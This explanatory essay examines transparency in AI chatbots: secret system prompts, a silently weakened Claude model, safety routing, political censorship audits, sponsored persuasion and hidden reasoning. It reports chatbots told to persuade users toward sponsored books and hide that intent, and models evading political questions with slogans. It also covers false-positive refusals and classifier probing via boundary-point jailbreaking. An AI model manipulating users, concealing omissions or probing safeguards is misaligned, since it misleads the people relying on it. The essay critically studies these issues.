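Companies have good reasons to keep some prompts private. Secrecy protects safeguards and keeps attackers from using the exact wording to write text that hijacks the model. A prompt can also be most of what distinguishes one product from another. Chen and colleagues point out that a competitor who obtains it can run it on any model at no cost.

The same paper cites research in which attackers extracted prompts from commercial systems more than 80% of the time. At that rate, secrecy mostly keeps the prompt from people who wouldn't attack the product. It still slows attacks down, and leaked copies can go out of date if a company revises its prompt often.

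Users seem to see reasons both for and against publishing system prompts. In a survey of 109 people by Neumann and colleagues, 89% wanted some transparency about the prompts, including 21% who wanted it only in certain situations. But 73% accepted security risks as a valid argument against publishing them, and 57% said the same of the risk of misuse. Only 27% wanted the full text, and 23% preferred a summary. Some wanted to see the instructions when the AI gave medical, legal or financial advice, or when it refused an innocent request.

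The respondents were fairly experienced users. Only 12% had been unaware that system prompts existed, and 44% used AI at least daily. The researchers also explained the subject before asking for opinions. The survey is therefore better evidence of what informed users want than of what most people would ask for unprompted. Respondents preferred summaries, but a provider that writes the summary can leave out an important instruction.

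Lin and colleagues propose that companies submit their prompts to independent auditors in confidence before launch. The auditors would apply common standards and certify the prompts that pass, and the public would see only the result. This answers most of the trade-secret objection and much of the security one. A single inspection would work badly because a company can change a prompt soon after it is certified. Auditors would need to see every revision and be able to confirm which version is running. They would also need to test the model's behaviour, since reading the text alone wouldn't have revealed the effect of the long role-play descriptions.

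### What US agencies can ask vendors to disclose

The US federal government is a deployer with enough buying power to demand this information. An executive order of July 2025 requires the language models the government buys to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them, so disclosing an otherwise forbidden instruction may make it permissible.

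In December 2025, Russell Vought, the director of the Office of Management and Budget, issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which explains how agencies must apply the order. It requires them to ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, documents describing the model or system, guidance for users, and a way to report bad outputs, but not for system prompts.

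An agency that decides it needs more information *may* ask for system prompts, especially those that govern how the model responds when information is incomplete or contradictory. It may also ask which outputs the vendor's filters restrict. If it buys through a reseller, it can ask what the reseller added, including further system prompts and classifiers, which it could miss if it reviewed only the provider's instructions. Any disclosure goes to the agency, but the memo gives members of the public who use the agency's chatbot no right to see it.

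The memo exempts national security systems and calls for agencies to amend existing contracts only where practicable. It lapses after two years unless the Office extends it. Hickok (2026) criticised it in Lawfare for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for other agencies, has since written its own contract clause. The June 2026 draft listed system prompts among the ways a vendor might introduce forbidden bias, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. It also let the government run unannounced tests, which would make it harder for a vendor to prepare a prompt for the test. But the draft excused vendors from documenting trade secrets, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks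 Feedback* (2026) notes, and a vendor could try to claim that its system prompt is one.

The final GSA clause took effect on 19 October 2026. It requires contractors to supply guidance, documentation and technical capability when compliance depends on how the model is configured and deployed, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A system prompt is part of a model's configuration, so an agency could argue that this duty covers it. But a contractor could meet a duty to explain its configuration without handing over the prompt.

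## Answers weakened or rerouted without notice

A system prompt usually applies to every conversation in a product. A provider can also treat particular requests differently, so that users asking about some subjects get weaker answers. It might use a *visible fallback*, routing a flagged request to a weaker model and telling the user. A *silent intervention* changes how the provider answers a request without telling the user. In June 2026 Anthropic announced a silent intervention for one kind of request and replaced it with a visible fallback within days, so the two can be compared on the same model.

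### The safeguard in the system card

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Its launch post described classifiers for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). If a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 would answer it, and Anthropic promised in the post that "users will be informed whenever this occurs". A fourth safeguard appeared only in the system card, a 319-page document on the model's safety and abilities. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) quotes the system card's passage on this safeguard in full and calls its omission from the launch post misleading.

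The fourth safeguard covered "frontier LLM development", or work on the most advanced language models. Anthropic's examples were machine-learning chip design, infrastructure for training across many machines, and pretraining pipelines, which prepare and feed in the text a model first learns from. For these requests, Anthropic wrote, "Fable 5 will not fall back to a different model." Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would limit its effectiveness through methods such as modifying the prompt, steering vectors or parameter-efficient fine-tuning.

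Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It expected little change in the model's behaviour apart from the weakening. If that was right, users could not detect the weakening from an answer's tone or manner.

The only published detail about how the safeguard performed is in the card's section on model welfare, where Anthropic considers whether its models might have interests of their own. Early prototypes of the safeguard made the model fail repeatedly at reasoning, and it showed apparent distress. An attentive user might have noticed something odd. With the version Anthropic launched, the model showed no more apparent distress than it did without the safeguard.

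Ready and others learned of the weakening of Fable 5's answers by reading the card, and objections began within hours of the release, Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nobody outside the company had detected the weakening from the answers themselves. Because Anthropic had disclosed the policy, people could argue about it, but they still couldn't tell whether it had affected any particular answer.

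### Why Anthropic chose silence

Anthropic gave several reasons for limiting this kind of help. It worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards, and its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, a spokesperson also cited national security. The United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and Anthropic didn't want Claude to help adversaries optimise their own chips. These are all reasons to restrict the model, but a refusal or a visible fallback would serve them too.

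Anthropic later issued a statement that withdrew the restriction and gave its reasons for hiding it. A user called frb1 reproduced the statement in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. Anthropic argued that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and that this robustness takes time to build. An invisible safeguard, it said, can have a narrower target, which let the company release the model quickly "with very few false positives", meaning harmless requests that the classifier flags by mistake.

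Telling users when a safeguard fires can lead to more false positives, because it helps attackers probe the classifier. An attacker who learns after every attempt whether the classifier fired can reword the request, try again and keep whatever gets through. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* cites boundary-point jailbreaking, a technique published by the UK AI Security Institute that automates this search. It has gotten past Anthropic's classifiers. To withstand it, a provider has to make the classifier fire on a wide band of similar requests, some of which will be harmless. Without a notice, the attacker has to judge from the quality of the answer whether the provider weakened it, so the provider can use a narrower band.

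Suppose, for illustration, that ordinary requests fail 20% of the time and weakened ones 60%. An attacker would need only one attempt to detect weakening if Anthropic gave notice of it, but without notice they could run 20 similar tasks and conclude that the answers had been weakened if eight or more failed. This test would raise a false alarm about 3% of the time and miss real weakening about 2% of the time. Each step of the attacker's search would therefore take perhaps 20 times as many attempts without notice, which would slow an automated attack but not stop a well-funded one.

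The attacker also has to know that the normal failure rate is 20%. Two commenters on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* disagreed about how hard it is to detect weakened answers. One expected Chinese developers to work out the pattern in a few hours and treat a weakened answer as a refusal, so only ordinary users would be fooled. The other replied that someone who has never seen Fable 5 do AI research at full strength has nothing to compare its answers with. The second commenter is probably right about the difficulty, but an honest researcher faces it too, and has less reason than an attacker to do 20 runs to check whether answers are being weakened.

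*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* raises but doesn't answer the question of why, if silent safeguards resist attack so well, Anthropic didn't use them against hackers and people seeking biological weapons, who seem more dangerous than rival AI developers. The statement suggests that Anthropic used silence to save time. It had run other kinds of classifiers for a while, but it wanted to release the model and didn't yet have a classifier for AI development that was robust enough to be visible. If so, the case provides little evidence about whether hidden safeguards are better in the long run.

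### What the critics objected to

A researcher might have Fable 5 write the code for a new training method and find that the resulting model is worse than expected. Either the method or the code is bad. Researchers normally judge which is more likely by how well the tool has done on similar work, but Fable 5's record on web pages or spreadsheets would not help them if Anthropic weakens it only for AI development. Running the code would reveal a crash, but it would be much less likely to reveal that working code trains the model inefficiently, so the researcher might abandon a good idea.

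Many critics called this sabotage, a stronger term than Anthropic used. The company described limiting effectiveness and didn't mention inserting faults. The distinction matters for judging the company's conduct, though it hardly helps the researcher, who sees the same disappointing result either way.

Mistakes by the classifier would also have gone unreported. Anthropic's earlier safeguards often fired on harmless requests, and users' complaints helped the company improve them, but users can't complain about a flag they never see. This also weakens Anthropic's main argument for silence, because only Anthropic could check that the invisible safeguard produced very few false positives. Users couldn't have checked the safeguard's scope either. If the affected share of traffic had grown from 0.03% to 0.3%, they might have noticed that the model seemed worse, but they couldn't have told a wider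 safeguard from an ordinary decline in quality.

The doubt spread well beyond the requests that Anthropic meant to affect. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* reports that when its author asked friends who work on AI safety whether their research would trigger the safeguard, almost none could tell, and they became very reluctant to use the model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports a similar worry about academic research, some of which involves training models and so can look a lot like a competitor's work.

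Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, argued in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that the policy looked more like protection of Anthropic's market position than a safety measure. Lambert found the cybersecurity and biology classifiers frustrating but accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use them, since users were notified when one was triggered, and asked why Anthropic didn't use the same kind of classifier for AI research. Outsiders can't determine the motive from the answers, because a model weakened for safety would give the same answers as one weakened for profit.

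### The chance that a failed answer was weakened

Anthropic's figure of 0.03% was reassuring for most users, but it is of little use to an organisation that builds AI models. The following illustrative example combines Anthropic's two estimates with invented failure rates of 20% and 60%, because Anthropic never published how much the safeguard weakened an answer.

Weakened requests make up 0.03% of all requests, and Anthropic said that fewer than 0.1% of organisations are affected. If each of those organisations sends an average amount of traffic, and all the weakened requests come from them, then at least 30% of their requests are weakened (0.03 ÷ 0.1). But AI developers may well use Claude more than most customers do. If they send ten times the average, that minimum drops to 3%.

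Now suppose a request fails. Writing *w* for the share of requests that the provider weakens, the chance that it weakened this one is

chance = (w × 0.6) / (w × 0.6 + (1 − w) × 0.2)

The top line is the number of weakened requests that fail, and the bottom line is the total number of requests that fail. The table gives results for 100,000 requests of each kind.

| Source of the requests | Share weakened | Weakened requests that fail | Other requests that fail | Chance that a failed request was weakened |
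|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected organisation, average traffic | 30% | 18,000 | 14,000 | 56% |
| Affected organisation, ten times average traffic | 3% | 1,800 | 19,400 | 8% |
| All of Anthropic's traffic | 0.03% | 18 | 19,994 | 0.09% |

The same failed result can therefore deserve strong suspicion or almost none, and the researcher can't tell from the answer which row applies. An organisation that studies AI safety doesn't know whether it belongs to the affected 0.1%, so it can't say whether the chance is nearer to 56% or 0.09%.

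A third of the weakened requests that fail would have failed anyway, since 20% of requests fail at full strength. In the first row of the table, which is the worst case, the weakening caused about 12,000 of the 32,000 failures, or 38%, so a researcher who blamed Anthropic for every failure would be wrong more often than right.

If a notice appeared on every weakened request and on no others, users would know which requests had been weakened. The researcher in the first row would see it on 18,000 of the failures and could take those tasks to another model. The other 14,000 would count as ordinary evidence about the code or the idea behind it. Even an imperfect notice would help a good deal. If it missed one weakened request in ten, 1,800 of the 15,800 failures without a notice would come from weakened requests, or 11%, compared with 56% if there were no notices at all.

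The notice lets the researcher know which failures to set aside, but it doesn't improve the answers. If the fallback model also fails 60% of the time, the researcher has just as many failures as before.

### The visible version and its cost

Late on 10 June, California time, Anthropic's developer account announced that flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 and that users would see this every time. Anthropic called the invisible version "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely. Lambert credited the company with acting quickly but said this did not fully repair the lost trust.

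Anthropic also rewrote the system card. The current section on safeguards describes only the visible fallback, and only the list of changes and the section on model welfare show that there was an earlier version. The original wording can still be found in articles and posts that quoted it at the time.

Anthropic warned in the announcement that visibility would "unfortunately mean more false positives" while it improved the classifiers, which would now have to be harder to get round. It didn't say how many more. One person who commented on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* had already been switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper and asking the model to fix it. The commenter thought the work was good and wouldn't have noticed the switch without the notice. This suggests that a false positive can do the user little harm, and shows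 how easily a fallback could go unnoticed if the provider didn't disclose it.

False positives seem to have become less common since then. As of September 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for frontier LLM development, biology and distillation had the lowest false-positive rates, according to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. False positives have been a bigger problem in cybersecurity. Anthropic acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* that a new cybersecurity classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. By the time it released Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic had reduced cybersecurity false positives to below their level at Fable 5's launch, though the classifiers still blocked some harmless work.

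Anthropic was right that visible safeguards would catch more harmless requests, at least for a while. But a false positive is less harmful when the user can see it, because they can reword the request, use another company's model or report the mistake. Anthropic relies on such reports to tune the classifiers. To justify hidden safeguards on these grounds, a provider would need to show that hiding them prevents enough false positives to outweigh the added harm of concealing the rest. Anthropic published nothing that would let outsiders make that comparison.

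Anthropic also makes probing its safeguards more expensive without hiding them. It charges for requests that its classifiers for frontier LLM development, biology or distillation block before the model has written anything, and says this is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks. A researcher whose harmless request triggers one of these classifiers also pays, which may be why Anthropic charges only in the categories where the classifiers make the fewest mistakes.

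### What a notice lets users check

When a fallback to another model is visible, testers can score the two models' answers separately. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself and 17.6% of those that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The combined score was 22.0%, which implies that the safeguards diverted roughly 15% of the tasks. If the interventions had been silent, testers would have seen only the combined score and taken it for Fable 5's ability. The gap between the first two scores doesn't measure how much the fallback lowered performance, because the diverted tasks may have been harder.

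The rate of fallback depends heavily on the work. Anthropic's launch post reported none in more than 95% of sessions, but in its tests on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks done by typing commands, 20.9% of Fable 5's trials hit a safeguard and continued on Opus 4.8. A programmer who read only the 95% figure would have had a poor idea of what to expect. Fable 5 scored 84.3% on the test, and Claude Mythos 5, the same model without those safeguards, scored 88.0%. These figures cover all of the classifiers, and most of the fallbacks may have had nothing to do with AI development.

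Anthropic's apps now notify the user when the model changes and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Users can also turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user decides what to do next.

The cause isn't always obvious from the notice. The classifiers scan everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory of earlier conversations, so text the user never typed can trigger a fallback. A researcher might upload a long technical report, ask only about its budget, and be moved to another model because of a paragraph on chip design.

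Anthropic treats deployers differently. When a classifier flags a request sent through its API, Anthropic by default blocks the request and returns a reason, with no answer from another model. The deployer can choose to have a fallback model answer instead, and Anthropic then records the switch in the data it returns. This information goes to the deployer's software, so users see it only if the deployer passes it on. If a hospital built its chatbot on Fable 5 and turned on the fallback without programming the chatbot to show the notice, a patient who asked about warfarin overdoses might get an answer from Opus without knowing it, just as if Anthropic had not disclosed the switch to anyone.

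The restriction has spread to another model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5.5 has similar classifiers for frontier LLM development and falls back to Opus 5. Anthropic's examples of what the classifiers cover now include writing kernels, the small programs that do a chip's basic calculations, for certain non-standard chips, and no longer mention pretraining pipelines. The old and new lists are only examples, so they don't show whether the scope has widened. But users who see the notices can compare what triggers them from month to month, which they couldn't have done under the original safeguard.

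Users still have to take Anthropic's word that it makes no silent interventions alongside the visible ones, because the absence of a notice isn't evidence that the provider didn't intervene unless it always gives notice when it does.

### ChatGPT's safety routing

Nine months before Fable 5, OpenAI rerouted some ChatGPT conversations, and in that case users noticed the change in the answers. OpenAI announced on 2 September 2025 that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those in which its system detected acute distress, to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had chosen. It expected reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, to handle such conversations better.

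Later that month, people who had chosen GPT-4o, the model involved in the flattery episode, complained that some replies seemed to come from another model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then explained on X that OpenAI was testing a safety router. He said it evaluated each message separately and switched models only temporarily, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

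OpenAI had a stronger reason to reroute these messages than to do so without notice. GPT-4o's tendency to agree with people could be dangerous for someone in a crisis, and a more careful model might serve them better. A notice in the middle of such a conversation could also feel like a rebuke. But the router also affected people who weren't in danger, and they were getting a different model from the one they had picked.

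Letting users ask which model is active is a weak form of disclosure because they must first suspect a switch. The router also handled each message separately, so an answer about one reply might not hold for the next. Users who liked GPT-4o became suspicious because they knew its style well. Someone new to ChatGPT would have had nothing to compare the replies with, and neither would the commenter who couldn't tell Opus 4.8's work from Fable 5's. OpenAI later added a label to rerouted replies, so users no longer had to recognise a model by its style.

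## Political omissions and paid influence in answers

A label on a rerouted reply shows users which model wrote it, but not what the model left out. As with the missing naproxen warning, every sentence in the reply can be true, and users can notice the omission only if they already know the missing information.

Whether users notice that a provider is holding information back depends on how it does so. A patient whose chatbot refuses to discuss painkillers knows to ask a pharmacist. If the chatbot discusses them but leaves information out, the answer still looks complete. The chatbot could also change the emphasis, for example by giving ibuprofen a long warning and naproxen half a sentence at the end. A careful reader would find the second warning, but a hurried one might think naproxen was the safer choice. With paid placement, the chatbot recommends one brand because the manufacturer paid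 for it. A label disclosing the payment lets the patient discount the recommendation, which would otherwise look like ordinary advice.

Political censorship and advertising are easier to study than most omissions because researchers know in advance what a provider might want to hide or promote.

### The audits of DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek lets users read the chain of thought of its R1 model. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, used this to look for material that the model considered and then left out. They took 646 topics from an archive of articles that Chinese authorities had suppressed. In February and March 2025 they asked R1, in Chinese and through DeepSeek's API, to comment on each one. They also asked about 20 topics unrelated to China, such as global warming. For each topic they calculated

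relevance score = (topic words in the answer / topic words in the chain of thought) × 100

A score of 0 means the model used the topic's words in its reasoning but none of them in its answer. The score was 0 for 72 topics (11.1%). Another 12 (1.9%) produced an error message or a blank reply. Neither happened with any of the 20 unrelated topics.

The score is a crude measure of omission. An answer that drops every topic word has usually changed the subject, which an attentive user would notice. But an answer can stay on the subject, leave out one important fact, and still score 100.

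Qiu and colleagues also gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated V3's response as the answer R1 should have given. Words such as "transparency" and "government" often appeared in V3's response but not in R1's answer. This is weaker evidence, because V3 received the reasoning as a new prompt and may have been commenting on it. The missing words also included "suggestion" and "improve", which is consistent with V3 commenting on the reasoning.

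### Suppression in the weights and in the hosted service

Four of the 12 blocked requests returned the error "Content Exists Risk" from the API, so a filter in DeepSeek's hosted service probably stopped them. The 72 evasive answers could have come from a filter or from the model's training. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1 also avoids political questions when people run the downloaded model privately. Answers from a private copy don't pass through DeepSeek's filters, so at least some of the suppression must come from the weights.

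Naseh and colleagues asked R1 30 questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects. It avoided every question on 66 of them. They also collected about 10,030 questions that R1 avoided but other companies' models didn't treat as harmful. R1 openly refused only 2.7% of these. It answered the other 97.3% with stock statements favourable to China, such as that Taiwan is "an inalienable part of China's sacred territory". It skipped its reasoning in all these cases, so users had no reasoning to compare with the answer.

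Training a model to avoid a topic takes little effort. Naseh and colleagues trained a small model on 1,000 ordinary examples and 30 evasive responses about Taiwan. The model then avoided 191 of 200 other questions about Taiwan. Its scores on mathematics and science tests hardly changed, so a customer who relied on those tests would not have noticed the evasion.

### Comparing models from several countries

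Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time and BaiChuan, another Chinese model, refused 60% of the time. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter on average, even excluding refusals. One model answered a question about internet censorship by saying that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law", without mentioning the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites. A reader who had never heard of the Great Firewall would have had no reason to look for it.

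The gap between the two groups was much smaller on less sensitive questions, so weaker technology can't fully explain it. Chinese rules from 2023 ban content that harms the nation's image and require many AI services to pass a security assessment before release. Pan and Xu think these rules are probably part of the cause but accept that their study can't prove it. Most of the models they tested also date from 2023.

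Pan and Xu found a refusal rate for DeepSeek about 19 times the 1.9% that Qiu and colleagues found, partly because the researchers defined refusals differently. Qiu and colleagues counted only errors and blank replies, while Pan and Xu also counted replies stating that the model couldn't answer. Naseh and colleagues, whose rates were the highest, counted stock patriotic answers as well. The researchers also asked different questions.

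Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, asked models for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, changing only whether the activity was in China, another country or an invented place. This avoided some of the difficulty of comparing different models. In English, four Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests about China, 24.0% of those about the other country and 28.5% of those about the invented place. One of them, Kimi, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city but directed the user to official channels when the cities were Chinese.

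When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, 23% of the answers were evasive without being refusals, compared with 2% in English. An audit that counted only refusals would have missed these answers. The experiment can't distinguish the effects of the companies' model training from those of their hosted filters.

American models have slants too. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and measured how favourable each description was, which can vary even when every statement is true. The results differed between regions and languages, and American models differed from one another on progressive values.

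A model's general caution can also look like censorship. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 helped with 83% of requests involving factual claims critical of China but only 70% of those involving harmless claims. Attributing a low rate of help on political questions to a government therefore requires comparing it with the rate on other questions.

### Chatbots that promote products

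In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people each choose an e-book using a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | People who chose one | Detection score |
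|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Only 22.3% of people noticed any bias when the chatbot tried to persuade them without a warning, and only 14.6% did when it also hid its intent. The labels roughly doubled the detection score, which is the share of the books a person named as promoted that were actually sponsored, or zero if the person noticed no bias. People also chose fewer sponsored books with the labels, but the drop was too small to rule out chance.

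Checking the chatbot's claims would have revealed little, because it rarely invented anything. It mostly changed the emphasis by giving the unsponsored books caveats and short, flat descriptions. These two techniques had the strongest association with choosing a sponsored book.

The researchers asked participants not to look the books up elsewhere, so the results apply to people who rely on the chatbot alone. Books are also cheap, and choosing one is a matter of taste, so people may be more careful with expensive purchases. After the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share of people who kept their book instead of taking a dollar fell by only about five percentage points in the persuasion conditions.

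People may not be able to resist the influence even when they notice it. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), a chatbot's steering changed the choices of 36% of participants. The steering also worked on people who correctly guessed what the chatbot was promoting.

Users' trust is also an unreliable sign of paid influence. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), a study of ads embedded in chatbot answers, 22 participants said the ads had lowered their trust, but most participants began to view the ads negatively only after the survey asked about them.

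### OpenAI's promise about ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. By October it offered them in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised that "we will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you", as quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent*. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *Test af annoncer i ChatGPT* (2026), repeats this promise and adds that the company will label ads and keep them visually separate from answers. At launch, ads appeared only on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan.

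OpenAI first kept ads away from health topics, but by August it allowed some health and finance ads, according to *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026). Southern counted four rule changes since March.

If OpenAI keeps its promise, ChatGPT's ads should work more like the neutral placements in Salvi and colleagues' experiment, which had little effect, than like the persuasive chatbot. Sponsored Agents, which OpenAI began testing in September, are closer to the persuasive chatbot. According to OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, a user who clicks on an ad can start a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors. The user can know that the agent is sponsored, but a similar warning in the experiment didn't clearly reduce persuasion.

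Outsiders can check the ad labels by looking at the screen, and they can study which users see ads. Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa did so on a large scale in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (2026). It is much harder to test whether advertising influences the answers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes a design in which one system selects ads and another writes replies. Users can't inspect either system. Even complete separation wouldn't stop a company from training its model to write answers that help sell ads, although there is no evidence that OpenAI does this.

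OpenAI also reports that the ads have had no effect on its measures of consumer trust. This is weak evidence that the answers are independent of the ads, since people in the experiments often failed to notice the influence. Outside firms are involved in pilot evaluations of "brand suitability", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), but these address advertisers' concerns about where their ads appear.

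An advertiser could make a better test possible by agreeing to run ads in some regions and not in others. Researchers would ask ChatGPT the same product questions in both groups of regions and count how often its ordinary answers named the advertiser. If the normal rate were 20%, they would need about 1,100 answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 25%, and about 6,500 from each to have the same chance of detecting a rise to 22%. OpenAI is already exploring region-based experiments to measure how well ads work. Comparing regions would still miss any influence that applied everywhere, such as a general reluctance to criticise companies that advertise.

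### How to compare answers

A user can find some omissions by comparing several models:

1. Ask each model the same question in a new conversation. Use models from different companies, and for a political question from different countries.
2. Split the answers into separate points and note which models made each one.
3. Look up the points that only some models made, using a source that no model wrote. The others may have omitted something true, or one model may have invented it.
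4. Ask the models that omitted a true point about it directly. A full answer suggests that they left it out for brevity, while a refusal or a slogan suggests a restriction.

Suppose three chatbots warn the patient about ibuprofen, two of them also mention naproxen, and one mentions aspirin. Comparing the answers gives the patient two more drugs to check with a pharmacist, and the patient didn't need to know beforehand what was missing. Trusting only the warnings that most chatbots gave would be a mistake, because the aspirin warning is correct even though only one gave it.

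The method fails when every model omits the same point. If each of three models independently leaves out naproxen 30% of the time, all three will omit it only 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If they leave it out for the same reason, that figure could be as high as 30%. Models can share omissions because they often learn from the same web pages, some developers train on other models' answers, and two products may run on the same model. Models from different countries can also share a bias. The American models that Liu and colleagues tested refused 22.9% of the requests about China and none about the other country.

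A user who has access to only one model can use Liu and colleagues' method and ask it the same question about a different country. If the answers differ greatly, the user has reason to look further, although the two countries' circumstances may explain the difference.

### When leaving something out is reasonable

Providers can fairly reply that every short answer leaves out most of what could be said. A patient with a sore back doesn't want a list of every drug that interacts with warfarin, so the model has to choose what to include, and no choice will suit everyone.

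Some omissions also protect the public. Naseh and colleagues separate refusals that all major models share, such as refusing to explain how to make weapons, from those specific to one developer. OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83% of an existing set of questions on topics sensitive in China, but many of those questions were harmful requests, so counting every refusal as political censorship would have exaggerated the problem. Agreement between companies doesn't prove that a refusal is justified, however, since they may share a commercial interest or face the same legal pressure.

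Any answer has to leave some things out, but this justifies omissions made for brevity better than omissions made under a hidden rule. A provider can't list everything a short answer leaves out, but it knows its own rules. The hospital's chatbot could say that it covers only the medicines in stock, and the patient would then know to ask a pharmacist about others. A provider that omits political facts to satisfy a government may be less free to say so.

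## Hidden reasoning, summaries and explanations

If the hospital's chatbot omits naproxen because of a rule about stocked medicines, the rule won't appear in the answer, but it might appear in the reasoning the model writes before answering. A patient who read "naproxen isn't in stock, so leave it out" would know what to ask a pharmacist. Most large providers withhold this reasoning, and the rule might not appear in it even if they showed it.

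### What a reasoning model writes

According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, Claude restates the question, tries approaches, abandons those that fail and checks intermediate results before it answers. This chain of thought is ordinary text. The blog post *what is reasoning* explains that the model writes special markers around it, and the provider's software sends the marked text to a separate stream. The provider can then show, shorten or withhold that text without changing the model.

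The model benefits from writing things down because of how it produces text. At each step it reads everything so far and adds one token. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this as

S(k+1) = S(k) + M(S(k))

where S(k) is the text after k steps, M is the model, and the plus sign means that the new token goes on the end. Each step allows only a limited amount of calculation, and only the text carries new information to the next step. A hard problem therefore needs many steps, with intermediate results written down along the way.

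Levy and colleagues compare this to solving a problem on a whiteboard when your memory is wiped every ten seconds and you can add only one word each time. You would write down whatever you needed to carry on, perhaps in a private shorthand. Someone who read the board later would see your notes but not the thinking you did between them.

### What providers show in late 2026

Customers who use Claude through Anthropic's API never receive the full chain of thought. They can get a reasoning summary, but newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, leave it out unless the customer's software requests it. The hospital's programmers would have to request the summary and then choose to show it to patients. Asking the model to put its reasoning in the answer may not work, because Anthropic warns in its guide that several models might refuse. Anthropic charges for the hidden reasoning tokens whether or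 not it returns a summary.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, according to *extended thinking*, an older version of Anthropic's guide, but the Claude 4 models that followed returned a summary.

OpenAI also withholds the full text of its hosted models' reasoning. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested OpenAI models on 22 cases from the European Court of Human Rights and reports that the reasoning summaries were often empty. The researchers graded only the final answers because they considered the summaries too unreliable. OpenAI does provide the full reasoning text for its downloadable gpt-oss models, according to its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*.

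The evidence on Google and xAI is weaker. *hidden chain of thought*, an unsigned online guide, reports that Google's Gemini returns a summary of its reasoning and xAI's Grok 4 returns a visible chain of thought. The guide is out of date on Anthropic and may be out of date on Google and xAI too.

A provider can also withdraw summaries from one product and keep them in another. In *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries*, a customer complained that OpenAI's coding tool Codex stopped showing summaries on 9 July 2026, although the API still returned them. OpenAI may dispute this account.

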